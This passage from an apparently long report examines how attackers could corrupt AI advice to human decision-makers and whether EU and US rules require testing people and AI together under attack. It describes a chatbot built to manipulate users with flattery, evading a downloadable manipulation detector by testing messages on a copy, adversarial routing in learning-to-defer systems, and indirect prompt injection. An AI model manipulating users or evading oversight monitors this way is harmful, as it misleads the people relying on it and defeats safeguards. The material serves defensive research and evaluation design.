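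An attacker may not need to control the screen to manipulate the confidence it shows. In Goodfellow and colleagues' panda example, changing the image took the network from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% confidence in "gibbon". *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes how to alter an image so that a model becomes less certain, whichever measure of uncertainty the system uses. Such changes could flood people with low-confidence answers to check.

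Another option is for the system to list several possible answers. The standard method, conformal prediction, uses past cases to work out how long the lists must be to include the right answer in, say, 90% of new cases. This works only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and an attacker can supply cases that don't. If an attack reached 5% of cases and removed the right answer from all of their lists, the share of all lists that include the right answer would fall only to 85.5%. A hospital that monitored only this overall share might not notice. None of the experiments in this section tested such lists with people.

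### Warnings and training

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested warnings as a defense against deliberate manipulation. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten set points, for example with flattery or one-sided praise for a hotel. A separate program checked the conversation for manipulation. In two of the five groups, an animated dog barked and displayed a warning when the program detected manipulation.

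| Safeguard | Steered suggestions people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that people had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a significant difference. With it, 13% of people chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 50% of those without a safeguard. The briefings may have helped too, but with only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed the effect. No group used an honest chatbot, so it is unclear how many of the suggestions people would have followed anyway.

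People resisted manipulation more often than they reported it. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message, and the dismissable warning did not significantly change that share. An evaluator who counted only reports would have concluded that the warning was useless.

False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector on average missed 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations and raised 4.1 alarms over the other 18 messages. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, the same rates would produce about 26 false alarms for each manipulation detected. People would probably learn to dismiss the warnings. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that this "alert fatigue" already occurs among physicians, and that prompts to think have sometimes made automation bias worse.

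The chatbot in this experiment followed set instructions and did not try to avoid detection. The detector was a language model that anyone can download, so a real attacker could test messages on a copy and send only those the copy did not flag.

The evidence for training is weaker. The effect of the briefings was not statistically significant. In the experiments described earlier, wrong advice still misled physicians who had general training in AI, and neither practice with altered mammograms nor payment for right answers helped much.

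### A second adviser

A second opinion can expose an error if the advisers disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one or more AIs, each right 70% of the time, on tasks such as predicting someone's income. People were more accurate with a small panel than with one AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. When most of the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

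The study had no attacker, but a calculation shows what one could do. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right in 78% of yes-or-no cases. An attacker who makes one adviser always wrong reduces that to 49%, because both of the others must then be right. That is better than relying on the corrupted adviser alone, but worse than the 70% from relying on a single clean one.

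An attacker who alters a scan that all three advisers read could make them agree on the same wrong answer, and in the experiment, agreement led people to over-rely on the advice. An attacker could also exploit the dissenter effect, since corrupting one adviser might be enough to make people doubt a correct majority. A second adviser therefore protects people best if it uses different data and comes from a different supplier.

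Even then, the first adviser might adapt. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment on this, in which a company's AI sometimes counteracts the advice of a second, personal AI.

### Withholding advice that doesn't help

An adviser can also stay silent when its advice would probably not improve the decision. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed one that estimates how likely its advice is to be right and how likely a particular person is to accept it. For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of error are equally bad, their rule amounts to contradicting the person only if

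p · (2q − 1) > α

Here p is the probability that the person accepts the advice, q is the probability that the advice is right, and α is the loss from dealing with a disagreement, as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose α is 0.1 and q is 0.8. If p is 0.6, the left side is 0.36, so the advice is worth giving. If p is only 0.15, the left side is 0.09, so the adviser withholds it.

The researchers tested this on simulated people, using data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one heart-disease simulation, the person was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI 78%. The ordinary AI's advice left the person worse off even when disagreements carried no penalty, whereas the selective adviser either helped or did no harm.

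The simulations had no attacker, and the rule depends on accurate estimates. If an attack lowers q to 0.2 while the system still estimates 0.8, then by the system's estimate each disagreement prevents an average of 0.26 wrong decisions, but it actually adds 0.46. The method also uses displayed confidence to predict whether the person will accept the advice. An attacker who raises the displayed confidence can cause the system to give advice and make the person more likely to accept it. Lowering it can stop the system from giving advice when the person needs help.

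People respond differently when an AI withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. The AI either advised on all eight or answered "No advice available" on two. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted that advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice, and 38.2% if it had not. The other participants accepted it 68.1% of the time if the AI had withheld advice and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

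In this experiment, the adviser withheld advice at random and the advice it gave was always right, so the experts' greater openness did no harm. An attacker could exploit that openness by making the adviser withhold advice on a few cases and then give a false recommendation.

### Systems that choose who decides

Some systems don't advise at all on certain cases. They decide whether the AI or a person should handle each one, an approach that researchers call learning to defer. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain, the ideal system passes case x to the person when

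P(person is right | x) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | x)

Some systems assign each case to an AI or to one of several experts. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can make small changes to the input that send the case to a decision-maker more likely to get it wrong. An untargeted attack steers the case away from the best choice, while a targeted attack steers it to a particular expert, who may be weak or may share the fees with the attacker.

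Their defence, called SARD, adds a penalty when training the part of the system that allocates cases:

ν · max ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖

Δ(x) contains the gaps between the scores the system gives the AI and each expert. The maximum is over every altered case x′ within a set distance of x, and ν is the weight of the penalty. Training with this penalty favours systems whose choice barely changes when someone slightly alters the case. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in an image-classification test.

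| | No attack | Untargeted attack | Attack favouring the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |

SARD lowers performance by 5.8 points when there is no attack and raises it by 32.6 points under the untargeted attack. On these figures, it is worthwhile if attacks affect more than about 15% of cases, or fewer if the attacker picks the cases that matter most. In an object-detection test, SARD barely lowered performance on clean images.

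Montreuil and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Under certain mathematical conditions,

shortfall ≤ ε₀ + C · ε₁

The shortfall is how much worse the system does under the strongest permitted attack than the best system of its type could. ε₀ is the AI model's own shortfall, ε₁ is how far training fell short of its goal, and C is a constant. Successful training therefore brings the system close to the best of its type, which may still perform poorly. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes to the input or attacks that falsify the screen.

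The guarantee assumes that the attack changes who gets the case but not what the AI or the experts answer. That assumption is reasonable for a person looking at faint noise, but not for Zhou and colleagues' redrawn mammograms, which often fooled specialists. The experts in the tests were simulated or were other models, so the tests did not account for fatigue.

Real experts can become less accurate within a single morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That is 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy cases. An attacker might therefore cause errors by sending one radiologist too many cases, even if she was initially the best choice for each of them.

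Mou and colleagues' own system tracks each expert's recent record and sends fewer cases to someone who is getting worse. They tested it with simulated experts, but not against an attacker who might falsify that record. Allocation can also fail by accident. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that small changes to a threshold sometimes made a system hand over every case.

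### Testing a safeguard against an attacker who knows of it

To test a safeguard, the evaluator should give the red team a working copy and have the red team's practice group use it too. The red team needs equal practice against the unprotected system, or the comparison will be biased. The table shows invented results for the two attacks, as the percentage of correct decisions.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
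|---|---|---|
| Normal advice | 80 | 78 |
| Attack designed for the unprotected system | 70 | 77 |
| Attack designed to beat the safeguard | – | 71 |

If tested only against the old attack, the safeguard appears worthwhile when more than about 22% of cases are attacked, because it adds 7 points under attack and loses 2 points otherwise. Against the new attack it adds only 1 point, so more than two thirds of cases would have to be attacked for it to be worthwhile. Under the previous section's sample-size formula and assumptions, detecting the difference between the results for the two attacks (77% and 71%) requires about 121 people per group, each making 20 decisions.

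Evaluators should state in the threat model which parts of the safeguard the attacker can reach. They should test a confidence display both against an attacker who can alter only the input and against one who also controls the confidence figure. For a system that allocates cases among experts, they should give real experts the altered inputs and record how many cases each expert receives. Otherwise, the test would miss errors caused by overload.

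## Do laws and standards require testing the person and the AI together?

The EU's AI Act and US medical-device rules both cover human users and deliberate attacks, but neither expressly requires a test in which people receive advice from an AI under attack. The AI Act comes closest to implying one. US rules require makers of some scan-reading tools to test radiologists and the AI together, but they don't require those tests to include attacks.

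### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt a system from these duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them as less risky.

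The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

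People who know about automation bias can still succumb to it. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians. A provider might try to meet this part of Article 14 with an on-screen warning, but testing whether users remember it would reveal little about their decisions.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. This requirement offers less protection if both people see the same altered photograph.

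Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from its interaction with people. The system must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err.

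Li and Yin's attack doesn't fit those examples, because the AI's answers stayed the same. The broader wording probably covers the attack, since an explanation is also an output. But that wording may not cover a company that manipulates the explanations shown to its own staff, because the company may be authorised to change them.

Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The requirement could apply to a diagnostic model that learns from decisions it has influenced. It doesn't mention changes in the users, such as doctors getting out of practice.

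### Do these duties add up to a joint test?

Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds they have set in advance. The tests must show that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 15. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

A provider could therefore test the model alone on altered images, test human oversight on ordinary cases and report both results. Annex IV's list of required documents makes this easy because it has separate entries for the assessment of human oversight, the test results and the cybersecurity measures. A joint test would fit under the test results, but the list doesn't mention one.

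There is still a good argument that some providers need to test the person and the AI together to comply. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to reduce risks in normal use, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A doctor who consults an AI about a scan that someone has secretly altered is using the AI normally. If technical defences stop most attacks, oversight has to deal with the rest, and the provider can only find out whether it does by testing with people.

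Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks which get past the defences would make the AI miss ten cancers. A provider that assumes radiologists would catch nine of them would expect one patient to go undiagnosed, but if radiologists would catch only four, six patients would.

A provider could reply that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) points out that the meaning of terms such as "sufficient robustness" depends on how people use a system, and that resistance to attacks needs different tests from stability when the data change. Until regulators define these terms, providers will have a lot of freedom to choose their tests.

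The closest thing to a joint test in official advice comes from a non-binding guide to human oversight by Spain's AI supervision agency. AESIA (2025) suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the guide's example, the AI for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds the mode, and the organisation that uses the system runs the test before release and as training. The mode works only in a test environment, so no patient receives the wrong dose.

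The exercise measures behaviour, which is much better than asking users whether they know about automation bias. But the guide sets no pass mark and doesn't compare users' decisions in the exercise with the decisions they make when given normal advice. The guide also uses planted errors, which an evaluator could replace with a red team's most convincing wrong answers to turn the exercise into a robustness test.

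### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons include late technical standards and delays by EU countries in setting up the responsible authorities.

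Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A scan-reading tool that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale without ever meeting Article 15, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it has to comply by 2 August 2030.

Providers that follow "harmonised" standards are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, is available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, so meeting it would not show that users can withstand an attack.

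Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists separate draft standards for human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management. Unless at least one requires testing the person and the AI together under attack, providers could follow all three and still test human oversight separately from resistance to attacks.

The rules for medical AI may change again. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of Articles 9 to 15. In December 2025, it also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's product list, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to products in that part, so any duty to test the person and the AI together would have to come from medical-device law. The July 2026 regulation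 did not move medical devices.

### How the United States reviews medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers users and attackers in separate guidance. Its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that representative users carry out a device's critical tasks in realistic simulations, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A task is critical if doing it wrongly could cause serious harm.

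Such a test can reveal a confusing button or a misleading display, but it is too small to measure the effect of an attack. If none of 15 people makes a particular mistake, as many as 18% of all users might still make it (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

A law passed in December 2022 requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to provide reasonable assurance of the devices' cybersecurity and to plan how they will deal with new vulnerabilities. The FDA's guidance recommends a threat model and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device.

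The cybersecurity guidance contains one link to human factors. If a manufacturer leaves users to manage a security risk, it should consider including the actions they must take in its usability tests. This most obviously applies to tasks such as responding to a security alert, but the same reasoning suggests that a manufacturer counting on radiologists to notice altered scans should test whether they can.

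In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers both usability and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats, but doesn't recommend tests in which users see advice corrupted by such attacks. The FDA had already recognised the need to test people and AI together in principles it issued with the British and Canadian regulators in 2021, which call for attention to the performance of the "human-AI team" and not just the model. Applying that principle to the threats in the draft would mean testing how the person and the AI perform together under attack.

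### People in the NIST taxonomy

Evaluators can use the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST to decide which attacks to test, though it is not a law. It groups attackers' goals by their effect on the AI system, such as making it unavailable, making it produce wrong outputs, or extracting private data. For generative AI, it adds misuse, where the attacker gets around the system's restrictions.

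People appear in the taxonomy mainly as a standard for whether a change to an image is visible, and as possible victims. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that someone else's AI will read, and the AI may then give its user a false summary. This is effectively an attack on an AI adviser, but the taxonomy has no category for the wrong decision the user may make as a result. An evaluator could test every type of attack in it without recruiting any users. NIST's ARIA programme does recruit users, but its pilot tested attacks and ordinary use separately.

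### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in a 2022 article that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. In his view, the policies then make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, since officials can point to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that sold it.

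The experiments described earlier lend the first objection considerable support, but they don't show that oversight always fails, since the advanced radiology residents resisted most of the misleading estimates. The second objection depends on what a law requires besides oversight. The AI Act also requires the system to be accurate and robust, so a provider can't comply just by having a person oversee a bad model. But the ten missed cancers in the earlier example show how Green's problem could still arise. The remaining risk looks acceptable because the provider has made an untested assumption about the radiologists.

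Defenders of oversight can reply that it works if organisations test it and give overseers enough time, training and authority. Article 26 of the Act requires some of this. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. However, the 2026 amendments make clear that the Act's general duty to promote knowledge of AI doesn't require anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

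Testing is harder to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are easy to carry out but may miss failures, with experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that anyone would press it in time. An experiment run by the provider can't establish whether oversight will work in practice either, because the organization using the system sets the working conditions. For example, a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour.

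The two sides partly agree. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns against treating oversight as a cure-all, and Green would accept it where there is evidence that it works. Green also wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to get that justification approved through a democratic process. A successful joint test would answer the objection that people oversee poorly, at least for that system and those users, but it wouldn't show that a government should be using the algorithm.

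### Which tests a scan-reading tool would face

The table compares the AI Act, once its duties apply, with US device review for an AI tool that marks suspected cancers on mammograms. A radiologist sees the marks and makes the diagnosis.

| Test | EU AI Act | US device review |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone on normal scans | Required | Expected |
| AI alone on altered scans | Expected where relevant | Depends on the threat model |
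| Radiologists with and without the AI | Not expressly required | Generally required for this type of tool |
| Radiologists using the interface | Oversight must work, but the Act prescribes no method | Expected |
| Radiologists given planted errors | Not required, but AESIA suggests it | Not expressly required |
| Radiologists given attacked advice | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
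| Radiologists' unaided skill after months of use | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |

EU medical-device law has its own requirements for clinical evidence, usability and IT security, so a European manufacturer would do more than the middle column shows. The NIST taxonomy would help an evaluator choose the altered scans for the second test, but it doesn't require any tests.

Suppose an attacker removes the signs of cancer from some scans, as Zhou and colleagues did. The US study of radiologists would measure how much the tool helps them with genuine scans, and the usability test would check whether they can read its marks. Penetration testing would check whether an outsider can reach the stored images, but even if it found a way in, the manufacturer would still not know how many cancers radiologists would miss in the altered scans.

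The US study would be a convenient place to test how altered scans affect radiologists who use the AI, because it already recruits radiologists, uses scans with known diagnoses and measures how well people do without the AI. The manufacturer would need to add a group that reads some altered scans, and enough radiologists to measure the effect.
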